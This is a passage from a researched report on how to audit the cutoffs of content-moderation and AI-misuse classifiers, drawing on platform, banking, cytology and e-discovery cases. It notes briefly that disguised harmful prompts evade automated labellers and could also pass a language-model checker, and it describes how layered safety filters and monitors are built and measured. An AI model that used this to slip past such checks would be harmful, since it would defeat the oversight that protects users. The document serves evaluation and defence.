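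Kappa can be misleading when harm is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), kappa was 0.50 for hate speech. For scams it averaged only 0.25 across languages, although annotators agreed on more than 97% of posts. In the invented service, reviewers who are right 90% of the time and make errors independently would agree on 82% of messages on either side of the cutoff. Their kappa would be 0.39 just below it and 0.63 just above it, only because fewer messages below it are harmful. An operator should therefore report raw agreement as well, and shouldn't conclude from a lower kappa that reviewers did worse below the cutoff.

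### Language models as reviewers

A language model can judge every message in the band for less than people would charge to judge a few hundred, and it can agree with a person about as often as another person does. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people agreed on 93% of a set of prompts and replies, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. A language model marked 163, and it agreed with the first person more often than the second person did.

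Different models, or different instructions, can give quite different verdicts. Oesterling and her colleagues had five older language models label material about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of it. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared hundreds of ways to use language models to screen people for depression from interviews. Two methods chosen at random gave opposite verdicts 44% of the time. The more accurate methods disagreed as much about people with few or no symptoms as about anyone else. Depression screening is very different from moderation, but an operator should at least settle on the model and its instructions before a review and test them on clear cases as well as borderline ones.

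Researchers now also use the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct language models' verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a model's sensitivity and specificity from items that people have labelled, then corrects the model's verdicts on the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when the model is little better than chance, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero.

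A greater danger in an audit is that the reviewer and the classifier make the same mistakes. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset. Among prompts originally labelled safe, people marked 18.7% as harmful when the prompt was written to disguise its purpose, and 7.0% when it was not. The study suggests that disguises fool automated labellers more than they fool people. If so, a disguise that gets a message past the classifier may also get it past a language model that checks the classifier.

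Suppose a reviewing model recognises 90% of harmful messages near the cutoff but only 20% of the 900 harmful messages that scored below 0.2, and never labels a harmless one harmful. It would find 180 of the 900. If the operator corrected for missed messages using the 90% rate measured near the cutoff, the estimate would rise only to 200. Having people review a random sample of low-scoring messages would reveal the error, but asking the same model several times wouldn't. Wawer and Chudziak gave five copies of one model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and acknowledge that the copies may still share blind spots.

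The copies were better at predicting which items people would dispute. When Wawer and Chudziak compared the copies' reasons as well as their decisions, the correlation with human disagreement rose to 0.41. An operator with too few people to review every message twice could use such a signal to choose which ones get a second human reviewer, as long as one person judges every message in the sample.

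## How do online platforms and AI companies review borderline cases?

Platforms and AI companies use human reviewers to judge many borderline cases, mainly to decide what to do with each one. The error figures they publish usually come from other sources, such as random samples of what users see, decisions reversed on appeal, or test sets. Few companies publish how often items on either side of a cutoff are harmful.

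### Sorting items by score

Platforms commonly use two cutoffs. The system acts automatically on items that score above the higher cutoff, ignores those below the lower one, and sends everything in between to moderators. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew et al., 2022) describes the two halves of this arrangement. When users have reported a post, a model removes clear violations and moderators review the rest. When posts are new and too numerous to read, a model approves the clearly harmless ones and moderators review the others.

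Suppose the invented service acts automatically on messages that score 0.9 or more, ignores those below 0.7, and has moderators read the 15,000 in between. If the moderators make no mistakes, they catch 3,000 harmful messages and clear 12,000 harmless ones. The system's precision then rises from 65% to 94% and its recall from 71% to 82%, although moderators read only 1.5% of the messages.

The best places for the two cutoffs depend on what a review costs. Let C_R be the cost of having a person judge one item, including the effect on the person of seeing it, and let *h* be the harm rate at a given score. Letting an item through costs *h* × C_FN on average, and acting on it automatically costs (1 − *h*) × C_FP. If reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest of the three options when

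C_R / C_FN < *h* < 1 − C_R / C_FP

If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, and reviewing an item is a tenth as bad as a false positive, people should review items where the harm rate is between 2.5% and 90%. Without reviewers, the best single cutoff would be at a harm rate of 20%. A service with two cutoffs therefore has to check the harm rate at each, and neither target is the one it would use for a single cutoff.

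Son and colleagues instead fix a minimum precision for automatic decisions, perhaps that of human moderators, and then look for the cutoffs that automate as many decisions as possible. This keeps the average quality of automatic decisions high, but the decisions nearest the cutoff can be much worse than the average. If the invented service required 80% precision, it could remove every message scoring above 0.9 and about 1,250 from the next band down, although 60% of those 1,250 would be harmless.

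Their method also covers services that combine several scores. In one example, a platform for children removes a picture if it shows a child and either a weapon or physical violence. A picture that scores just below the weapon cutoff isn't borderline if it shows no child, because lowering the weapon cutoff wouldn't change the decision. An auditor of such a system should apply the old and new cutoffs to the same items and sample from those whose outcome changes.

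Some tools rank items for review instead of setting a cutoff. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, Google's Content Safety API gives images and videos a higher review priority the more likely they are to be abusive. Moderators then work down the list until they run out of time, so the effective cutoff changes from day to day.

### Why the queue is not an audit sample

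A moderation queue produces thousands of verdicts on middling scores, but it provides only a partial borderline review because it covers one side of each of the two cutoffs. Moderators at the invented service see messages just above 0.7 and just below 0.9. They don't see the messages just below 0.7, which would show whether the lower cutoff should come down, or those just above 0.9, which would show whether the automatic removals are safe. All of the system's remaining errors, 500 false positives and 1,700 misses, are among the messages they don't see.

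Even within the queue, some items never get a verdict. If moderators have time for only 10,000 of the 15,000 messages and start with the highest scores, they never reach the lower half of the band from 0.7 to 0.8. User reports also add items for reasons that have little to do with the score. If reported messages scoring 0.72 go to the front of the queue and unreported ones with the same score wait at the back, the messages that get verdicts will probably be more harmful than the others at that score.

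Moderators may also see the complaint and the user's past violations, so a decision to remove a message can reflect the user's record as much as the message itself.

The same staff can also do an audit with little extra work. The system could add a small random sample of cases from just below the lower cutoff and just above the higher one, draw another from inside the queue, and show them all to reviewers without scores or history. The operator should use the verdicts on these samples to check the cutoffs.

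### What the queue adds to accuracy

In *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, Andersen and Maalej (2022) measured how much people can improve a classifier's decisions by judging its least certain cases. One of their three tasks was to find toxic comments among 10,000 from Wikipedia. They simulated human moderators by replacing the classifier's answers for those cases with the dataset's labels.

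| Classifier | F1 before review | Share of comments reviewed | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 94.1% | 23.9% | 99.37% |
| A simpler neural network | 90.6% | 31.6% | 98.10% |

When every comment gets exactly one label, the version of F1 used here equals the share of correct decisions. DistilBERT therefore made about 590 errors before review and 63 afterwards. Moderators would have read about 2,390 comments to correct 527 errors, or one error for every 4.5 comments. If they had picked comments at random, they would have found one error in every 17 comments.

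A stopping rule determined the shares reviewed. Andersen and Maalej compared the accuracy gained by reviewing the least certain comments with the gain from reviewing the same number at random, and stopped where the gap between the two was widest. At that point, the next comment is no more likely to be misclassified than a random comment from the whole set. The rule helps avoid wasted effort, but it doesn't consider how serious an error is. A service that considers misses very serious should keep reviewing well past that point.

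Andersen and Maalej acknowledge that they assume moderators never make mistakes. If moderators were right about only 90% of the comments they read, they would leave about 239 errors among them, and the final accuracy would be about 97%. That is still better than 94.1%, but nearly half of the reduction in errors would be lost. Andersen and Maalej also point out that their method can't find errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

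These models were small even in 2022, and far better ones are now available, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still good evidence that reading uncertain cases improves decisions, but it wasn't designed to test a cutoff. It could count the 63 remaining errors only because every comment already had a label, whereas a live service has no labels for the comments its moderators skip.

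### What platforms measure with random samples

Meta and YouTube base their main public measures of harm on samples of what people view, rather than on the moderation queue. Meta measures *prevalence*, the share of content views that are of material breaking its rules. Wei and colleagues report that the company takes a sample of content people saw on Facebook and has it labelled. A typical result was that 2 in 1,000 views were of hate speech. YouTube's *violative view rate* is similar. YouTube takes a sample of views and sends the videos to reviewers. When it first published the measure in 2021, it estimated that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules.

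Counting views gives a violating post with 10,000 views 10,000 times the weight of a post with one. This makes sense when the harm grows with the number of people who see a post, but less sense for a private threat, which does its damage with a single view.

Wei and his co-authors point out that prevalence can be turned into recall:

recall = violations acted on / (total items × prevalence)

Wei and colleagues suspect that large platforms already do this calculation privately. Outsiders can't easily do it from published figures. The formula uses the share of items that are harmful, while Meta and YouTube publish the share of views that go to harmful items. The numerator must also exclude mistaken removals, so the total number of removals isn't enough.

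Prevalence is a poor guide to how well any particular cutoff works, because it also rises if users post more harmful material, moderators take longer to act, or the recommendation system shows borderline posts to more people. The weighted line described earlier, which estimates the harm rate at a cutoff, came from Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook, so the company has the means to review borderline cases. But its regular public reports give prevalence and the number of posts removed, not the results of such a review.

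### Meta's higher cutoffs in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would raise its cutoffs for removing posts. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that its systems would need "a much higher degree of confidence" before removing a post. They would also stop searching for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. Kaplan wrote that Meta had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

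If one or two in ten removals were mistakes, precision was 80% to 90%, but that is an average over all removals. Near its cutoffs, Meta could have been removing mostly harmless posts, in which case raising the cutoffs mainly spared posts that should have stayed up, or it could have been right about most of them.

In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said it had roughly halved enforcement mistakes in the United States since the previous quarter. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta called these increases small and attributed them partly to more people sharing such content.

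Raising the cutoff should reduce the number of harmless posts flagged by mistake, but it also lets more harmful posts through. Counting only the mistakes avoided therefore can't show whether the change was worthwhile.

Meta's prevalence figures can't isolate the effect of the higher cutoffs. With simple random sampling, Meta would have needed to label about 195,000 views in each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.065% to 0.09%. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show whether the rise came from new posting habits, the higher cutoffs or the decision to wait for user reports. Meta could have separated these causes by having reviewers read a random sample of the posts that the old cutoffs would have removed and the new ones left up. A few hundred verdicts for each type of violation would have shown roughly how many harmless posts the new cutoffs spared for each harmful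 post they allowed. Meta's report for the quarter doesn't include such a comparison.

### The EU's duty to report errors

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires providers that moderate content automatically to describe their systems, including their purposes and safeguards, and to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means". Most providers must do this at least once a year. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and, under Article 42, break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

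As Wei and colleagues argue, the wording leaves open which measure to use, which items to test and whose judgment counts as correct. A platform could choose the version that makes it look best. The invented service could calculate all of the following from the same month of traffic.

| Possible "rate of error" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 6,200 / 1,000,000 | 0.62% |
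| Share of flags reversed on appeal | 350 / 10,000 | 3.5% |
| Share of harmful messages missed | 2,700 / 9,200 | 29.3% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 3,500 / 10,000 | 35% |

The second row assumes that one in ten wrongly flagged users appeals and that all of those appeals succeed. Meta has used a similar measure in its reports under the Act, the share of automated removals that it later reversed. Reversals are easy to count and each one is a real correction, but their number depends heavily on how many people appeal. If the service made its appeal form harder to find, its reported error rate would fall. Reversals also don't measure how much harmful material the system missed.

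Wei and his co-authors read "accuracy" as precision and recall. They support this reading with another EU statute, the AI Act, which also uses the word without defining it. A footnote in the expert guidelines behind that act says accuracy may not be the most appropriate measure for every use and mentions F1, false positives and false negatives as alternatives. The footnote supports a broad reading of the word but doesn't oblige platforms to adopt one. Wei and his co-authors warn that a platform reporting only F1 could hide whether it removes too much or too little.

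The European Commission has since introduced standard templates, and platforms had to start collecting data for them in July 2025. The templates make reports easier to compare only if platforms also calculate the numbers the same way. The article doesn't require anyone to publish a cutoff or the harm rates around it, so a platform could comply without ever having reviewed a borderline case.

### Comparing comments on either side of a cutoff

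In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West compared Facebook comments just above and just below a cutoff. They examined 412 million comments to find out how removing a comment affects what people post afterwards, rather than to audit the cutoff.

Comments that score just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike, except in how the system treats them. If the conversations that follow differ, the removal is probably the cause. Comparing removed comments with all the others would have been misleading, because the removed ones are nastier and tend to appear in angrier conversations. Economists call the comparison at the cutoff a *regression discontinuity*. This one was "fuzzy", meaning that crossing the cutoff changed the chance of removal without fully determining it. In such cases, researchers divide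 the jump in later behaviour at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of removal.

In threads of 20 comments or fewer, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by people other than its author. People whose comments were deleted also broke fewer rules afterwards, and this effect lasted longer than any drop in how much they commented. Hiding comments had small effects that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

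This doesn't show whether Facebook's cutoff was in the right place. The researchers didn't need to know whether each comment near the cutoff broke the rules, which is what a borderline review tries to find out. Deleting harmless comments might also make a thread calmer, but those deletions would still be false positives.

The two methods can work together. The best cutoff depends on how bad a miss is, which is usually a matter of opinion. If leaving up one abusive comment leads, on average, to 0.5 more abusive comments, an operator who had counted only the first should treat a miss as about 1.5 times as bad as before. The estimate is most reliable for comments near the cutoff, which are the ones a small change in the cutoff would affect.

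### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

Companies that detect images of child sexual abuse have traditionally published very little about how well their tools work. Software can recognise a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list, but finding a new one requires a classifier. Fewer than five such classifiers are commercially available, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, and most platforms that name an outside supplier use either Thorn's or Google's.

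In November 2026, OpenAI announced a free classifier for vetted organisations in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which explains how the model was built and tested. The card covers tests on stored and live images, trials by partner companies and the choice of which version to launch. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it was asking the industry for such cards before this one existed.

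Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, among images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to be abusive, because a similar number of abusive images was found among 52% as many flags (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9).

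This is a much better result than raising the cutoff alone would normally produce. Suppose the old tool flagged 10,000 images, of which 1,000 were abusive. The new one would flag 5,200 and still find about 1,000 abusive ones, so reviewers would look at 4,800 fewer harmless images. Raising the old tool's cutoff enough to save that much work would almost certainly have missed some of the 1,000.

The two tools may miss many of the same images, so catching equal numbers doesn't show how many abusive images get through. A better classifier can also still have a badly placed cutoff. Lowering the new one's cutoff a little might catch many more abusive images while adding only a few flags, or it might add thousands of flags and catch hardly any more. Finding out which would require reviewers' verdicts on images that score just below the cutoff.

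Three early partners also reported results, each using a different measure. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI models that generate images, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images. This figure is close to precision, but it covers only the highest scores, so precision near the cutoff is probably lower. At invideo AI, a video company, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is its recall for that kind of material only. An organisation choosing a cutoff can't combine these figures, and none of them measures how the classifier performs on images near the cutoff.

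Measuring precision on a stored test set can't replace reviewing borderline cases. ROOST, citing the model card, notes that precision can be very different on real traffic, where abusive images make up a far smaller share. ROOST also says that OpenAI hasn't yet tested the classifier on video and that it performs less well on images of the youngest children.

### Unequal detection rates

The card also breaks down results by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights a racial gap in these results. The classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, about 2.5 to 4 times the miss rate for the other groups.

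Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that, if the test images reflect real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes. Other developers don't publish such cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better. Camille François, who co-wrote the article, works at ROOST, a launch partner, but a launch partner would have little reason to emphasise this criticism.

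A gap in recall alone doesn't show what to do about the cutoff. The classifier may consistently score images of Black children too low. If so, a large share of the images just below the cutoff in that group would be abusive, and correcting the scores would help a great deal. Or the classifier may be worse at telling abusive images from harmless ones in that group. The missed images would then be scattered among many harmless ones at low scores, and only better training would fix the problem. Comparing the share of abusive images just below the cutoff in each group would help distinguish these cases.

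Reviewing borderline cases is much harder for child sexual abuse images than for written insults. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so OpenAI had to train and test its classifier on restricted data with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such material. People who view the images risk lasting psychological harm. To check cases below the cutoff, reviewers would also have to look at private pictures that nothing had flagged, most of them presumably harmless. Organisations that want to use the classifier must have a way to review and report what it flags, but they are not required to review what it lets through.

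The harm a false positive does depends on what follows the flag. When a ChatGPT user tries to find abusive material, OpenAI now issues a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A wrongful report is far more serious than a wrongful 24-hour pause, so a company with escalating penalties has good reason to require a higher harm rate for each successive step and to check each step separately.

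### Cutoffs for other misuse classifiers

OpenAI tested its image generator's filters with prompts written to produce images that break its rules, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the image was a violation. OpenAI then counted how many violations its filters caught, with one layer checking the prompt and another checking the image.

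| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images judged to break the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| "Safe output" | 99.1% | 99.2% |

A second filter helps much more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two filters' misses were independent, both would have missed about 20 of the 685 violations in standard mode and 56 of the 464 in thinking mode. They actually both missed 27 and 58, so the overlap in their errors was fairly small. However, ten judgments by one grader can all repeat the same mistake, and the table omits violations that the grader overlooked.

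The "safe output" figure is less informative because it counts an image as safe if the grader found nothing wrong with it or if a filter caught it, so blocking a harmless image doesn't lower the score. A filter that blocked every image would score 100% on this measure and on recall. The card doesn't report a false positive rate, a cutoff or a review of borderline cases for these filters. For images that might help someone make a biological weapon, it reports that recall and precision in a test on 772 images were comparable to those of OpenAI's text filters, but it doesn't give either number. OpenAI acknowledges that its prompts don't represent ordinary use, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often the filters fail in practice.

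Anthropic has published more about false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the company's filters against requests for help with the most dangerous weapons. A classifier that needs little computing checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second one, which needs more computing and makes the final decision. This is score-based routing with a second model instead of moderators. Setting the first cutoff too low mainly adds computing, so Anthropic can set it cautiously. The complete system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

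Even if every refusal were a mistake, that number would limit false positives to about one in 2,000 harmless exchanges. But it doesn't measure what share of the refusals were mistakes or how many dangerous requests got through. A cutoff that is too high would also produce a low refusal rate.

For self-assessment, in which Claude reports on its own conversations, Anthropic gave the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Fixing the false positive rate is a popular way to choose a cutoff because harmless traffic is plentiful and the workload is predictable. However, this method considers only how harmless items score, so the cutoff would stay the same even if harmful messages just below it became ten times as common. Comparing verdicts on the two sides of the cutoff would reveal such a change, but neither of Anthropic's figures comes from that comparison.

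## What happened when banks, medical laboratories and lawyers used similar checks?

Banks have long sampled cases just below a cutoff. At one American bank, such a test found a serious problem, but nobody fixed it. Medical laboratories recheck some of the cervical smears they have called normal, and lawyers sample documents that software has marked irrelevant. The laboratories and lawyers look beyond borderline cases, so their experience is more useful for measuring misses.

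### Money-laundering alerts at U.S. Bank

American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Software flags unusual activity, an investigator looks into each alert, and the bank files a report if there seems to be no innocent explanation. Banks check the thresholds for these alerts with the above- and below-the-line tests that Vis describes. For example, a rule might raise an alert when a customer deposits more than $50,000 in cash in a month. Investigators would sample customers just above the threshold, who deposited $50,000 to $60,000, and just below it, who deposited $40,000 to $50,000. The bank can raise the threshold to save work if hardly any of the customers above it are suspicious, and should lower it if many of those below it are.

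U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the country, ran below-the-line tests for about five years. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) records what happened, as does the accompanying lawsuit, the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *United States Department of the Treasury vs. U.S. Bank National Association* (2018).

One of the bank's monitoring tools scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account, and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. Instead of setting a cutoff score, the bank fixed the number of alerts, which it cut from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009 even though the bank was growing. It also ran 22 rules, known as Queries, and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. Under a cap, the effective cutoff rises whenever suspicious activity increases, so an account could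 avoid an alert just because others looked worse.

From 2007 to April 2012, investigators reviewed samples of alerts that fell just below the Query limits. According to FinCEN, staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York gives averages from 30% to 80%. Lowering the limits slightly would have added one needless investigation for each extra report if the rate was 50%, or 2.3 if it was 30%. The limits therefore made sense only if failing to report a suspicious transaction was at most about twice as bad as investigating an innocent one.

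Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but that would have meant more work for a small team. The bank had about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. The officer in charge of the programme had warned in 2009 that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should investigate more alerts because of the tests. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests and kept the limits. FinCEN concluded that the bank did so because the tests showed it was failing to address an ongoing problem.

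In 2014, the bank hired a consultant to examine the caps after questions from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the Query limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. The Wilson interval for that share is 28% to 50%, so even this small sample was enough to show that the bank was missing a lot of suspicious activity below the limits.

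The bank then re-examined old transactions, but only from selected six-month periods. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million in suspicious activity, to the suppressed alerts. The full number of missed reports was probably much higher, because the bank did not re-examine the other periods. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty, and the bank's parent company admitted willfully failing to maintain an effective programme.

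### What the bank's tests could not show

The tests measured how often suspicious activity occurred just below the limits, but not how much the bank was missing in total. The bank's later searches of old transactions produced about 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. These searches covered several gaps in the bank's monitoring, so the comparison with the earlier tests is rough. Still, applying the 50% rate to every suppressed alert would probably have greatly overestimated the number of missed reports.

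The tests also couldn't reveal suspicious activity that the bank missed for other reasons. A Query raised no new alert on an account that had produced one in the past 90 days. A review of three Queries in 2013 concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,900 productive alerts. The software also didn't monitor Western Union transfers by people who weren't customers of the bank. When the bank re-examined six months of Western Union transfers, it filed 431 late reports. A moderation service could have similar gaps if it exempts trusted accounts or never scores certain kinds of message.

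### Who controls the test

The investigators at U.S. Bank could find the problem but couldn't change the alert caps. The managers who could change them would have had to pay for more investigators, so they had a stake in the result, like the teachers who marked Regents exams from their own schools. The managers could also end the tests and controlled what others learned about the results. In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

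An operator can reduce this risk by deciding before a review who outside the team will see the results and who must act on them. The manager who pays for the reviewers shouldn't have sole power to cancel the reviews. If a company sets its cutoff based on how many flags its moderators can handle, it should record that reason along with the harm rate just below the cutoff. Its executives can then see how much harm they are accepting to save on staff.

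US supervisors expect banks to follow similar principles. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the manual that bank examiners use, calls for managers to test their thresholds periodically and for someone independent to validate the monitoring system. It also says banks shouldn't base the number of alerts solely on how many staff they have. FFIEC acknowledges that no bank can detect every illicit transaction.

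In April 2026, US banking agencies replaced their guidance on models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the change and withdraws a separate 2021 statement on models for money-laundering compliance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends "effective challenge", which means critical review by independent experts with enough influence to bring about changes, an influence U.S. Bank's investigators lacked. The guidance isn't enforceable, and it may not cover simple alert rules because it excludes rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

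FinCEN proposed its own changes in the same month, according to the law firm Debevoise's *From Check-the-Box to Effectiveness* (2026). The proposal would keep independent testing, but auditors shouldn't substitute their subjective judgment for a bank's decisions about its programme's design, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. An auditor could presumably still challenge a threshold if half the transactions just below it should have been reported, because that is evidence about whether the programme works.

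### Rescreening cervical smears

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a technician examines a slide of cells for cancer and for changes that could lead to it. Abnormal cells are easy to overlook, so US regulations in the eCFR require a supervisor or experienced technician to rescreen at least 10% of the cases technicians call negative before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory must select these cases at random from its whole caseload and include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor must also confirm every slide that a technician calls abnormal.

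Laboratory regulations limit each technician's workload based partly on whether reviewers agree with their negative results. U.S. Bank, by contrast, limited its search for suspicious activity to fit the size of its staff.

In September 1995, the FDA approved the AutoPap 300 QC system, a machine that scored slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. Laboratories could then rescreen the highest-scoring slides that technicians had judged negative, typically the top 10% or more, instead of a random sample. This resembles reviewing cases just below a classifier's cutoff, except that a person made the original decision and the machine supplied the score. AutoPap therefore worked as a second detector, and could give a high score to a slide that the technician had thought was clearly normal.

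*The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) compared the two approaches using a clinical trial with 25,124 slides. In the table, a slide counts as abnormal if it has atypical cells, the mildest category of abnormality, or anything more severe.

| | Routine manual rescreening | AutoPap rescreening |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases found | 11 | 80 |
| False negative rate of the rescreening itself | 73% | 34% |
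| Reduction in the laboratory's false negative rate | less than 1 percentage point | 5.7 percentage points |

AutoPap did better because it directed people to the slides most likely to be abnormal. Reviewing the invented service's highest-scoring unflagged messages would have a similar advantage. The top 10,000 contain 1,000 misses, while 10,000 unflagged messages chosen at random would contain about 27.

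PAPNET was another computer system for choosing what to rescreen. Chang and Blank, two doctors writing for the cancer information site OncoLink, argue that it reduced the false negative rate too little to justify its much higher cost per patient. They preferred the random 10% check.

### Why rescreening does not give the miss rate

Directed rescreening alone can't measure a laboratory's miss rate, because slides with low scores are never selected. This is the verification bias described earlier.

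The sample that US regulations require is also hard to use for an estimate, because it mixes random cases with high-risk ones. Laboratories don't all define high risk the same way. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports that 78.5% of 492 laboratories included patients with untreated abnormal smears from the previous year, and 67.3% included those with a recent abnormal biopsy. A laboratory could correct for the mixture with sampling weights, but only if it recorded each case's chance of selection.

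Even a random sample would give the wrong answer if the people rescreening it missed most of the abnormal slides. Most US laboratories measure their sensitivity (the equivalent of recall) at well above 95% by rescreening, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009). Large blinded studies, however, put it at around 80%.

Suppose technicians examine 1,000 abnormal slides, catch 800 and miss 200. A second person then rescreens every negative but recognises only 30% of the missed slides, or 60. The laboratory would calculate its sensitivity as 800 out of 860, or 93%, although the true figure is 80%. To correct the estimate, the laboratory would need to know that 30% rate, but it can't learn it from the negatives because nobody knows which of them are abnormal.

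Laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom use *rapid prescreening* to avoid this problem. Someone looks briefly at each slide before its full examination, while the abnormal slides are still mixed in with the normal ones. The laboratory can then work out what share of the abnormal slides the quick check catches. If it catches half, the laboratory doubles the miss rate that the check revealed.

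Renshaw, Brimo and Auger applied this method to 51,792 smears at a Montreal laboratory, where most people spent 45 to 90 seconds on each quick check. The laboratory's corrected sensitivity was 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next. Individual technicians' sensitivity ranged from 64% to 100%. The correction may be too small, because the slides that the full examination misses are probably also harder than average for the quick check to catch.

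A safety classifier's operator can apply the same idea with known-answer items, by hiding confirmed harmful messages in a review of unflagged ones.

### The elusion test in lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side can request relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those labels to predict which of the others are relevant. The lawyers may never read the documents that the software predicts are irrelevant.

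Lawyers use an *elusion test* to check for relevant documents that their review software missed. They read a random sample of the documents the software set aside and calculate the *elusion rate*, the share that are relevant. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes this rate as a proxy for recall, with a low rate indicating high recall.

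The objection is that a low elusion rate can also occur when recall is poor. Recall depends on how many relevant documents the search found as well as how many it missed:

recall = found / (found + elusion rate × documents set aside)

If the software sets aside 900,000 documents and the elusion rate is 0.5%, it has missed 4,500 relevant ones. The table shows the recall of three searches with this elusion rate.

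| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40,500 | 4,500 | 90% |
| 4,500 | 4,500 | 50% |
| 500 | 4,500 | 10% |

In all three cases, the company could truthfully report that 99.5% of the documents it set aside were irrelevant. When relevant documents are rare, even a useless search has a low elusion rate. If the invented service flagged nothing, its elusion rate would be only 0.92%.

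Even if a sample contains no relevant documents, the search may have missed many. By the rule of three, finding none in 2,000 means the elusion rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,350 missed documents out of 900,000. For the search that found 500 relevant documents, recall could then be as low as 27%.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A court order in a case about alleged price-fixing by chicken producers avoids relying on the elusion rate alone. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, sets out the following samples for a company that uses technology-assisted review:

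| Where the documents come from | Random sample |
|---|---|
| Documents the review identified as relevant | 500 |
| Documents a person judged irrelevant | 500 |
| Documents the software excluded from human review | 2,000 |

The company mixes the 3,000 documents, and a lawyer who knows the case judges each one without seeing its group or any earlier label. To estimate recall, the company then weights each group's results by the group's size, as in any stratified sample.

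Under the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but adequacy also depends on whether the missed documents contain anything new or important. A review with 85% recall could be inadequate if it missed the few emails that would decide the case, while one with 65% recall might have missed only near-copies of documents it had already found.

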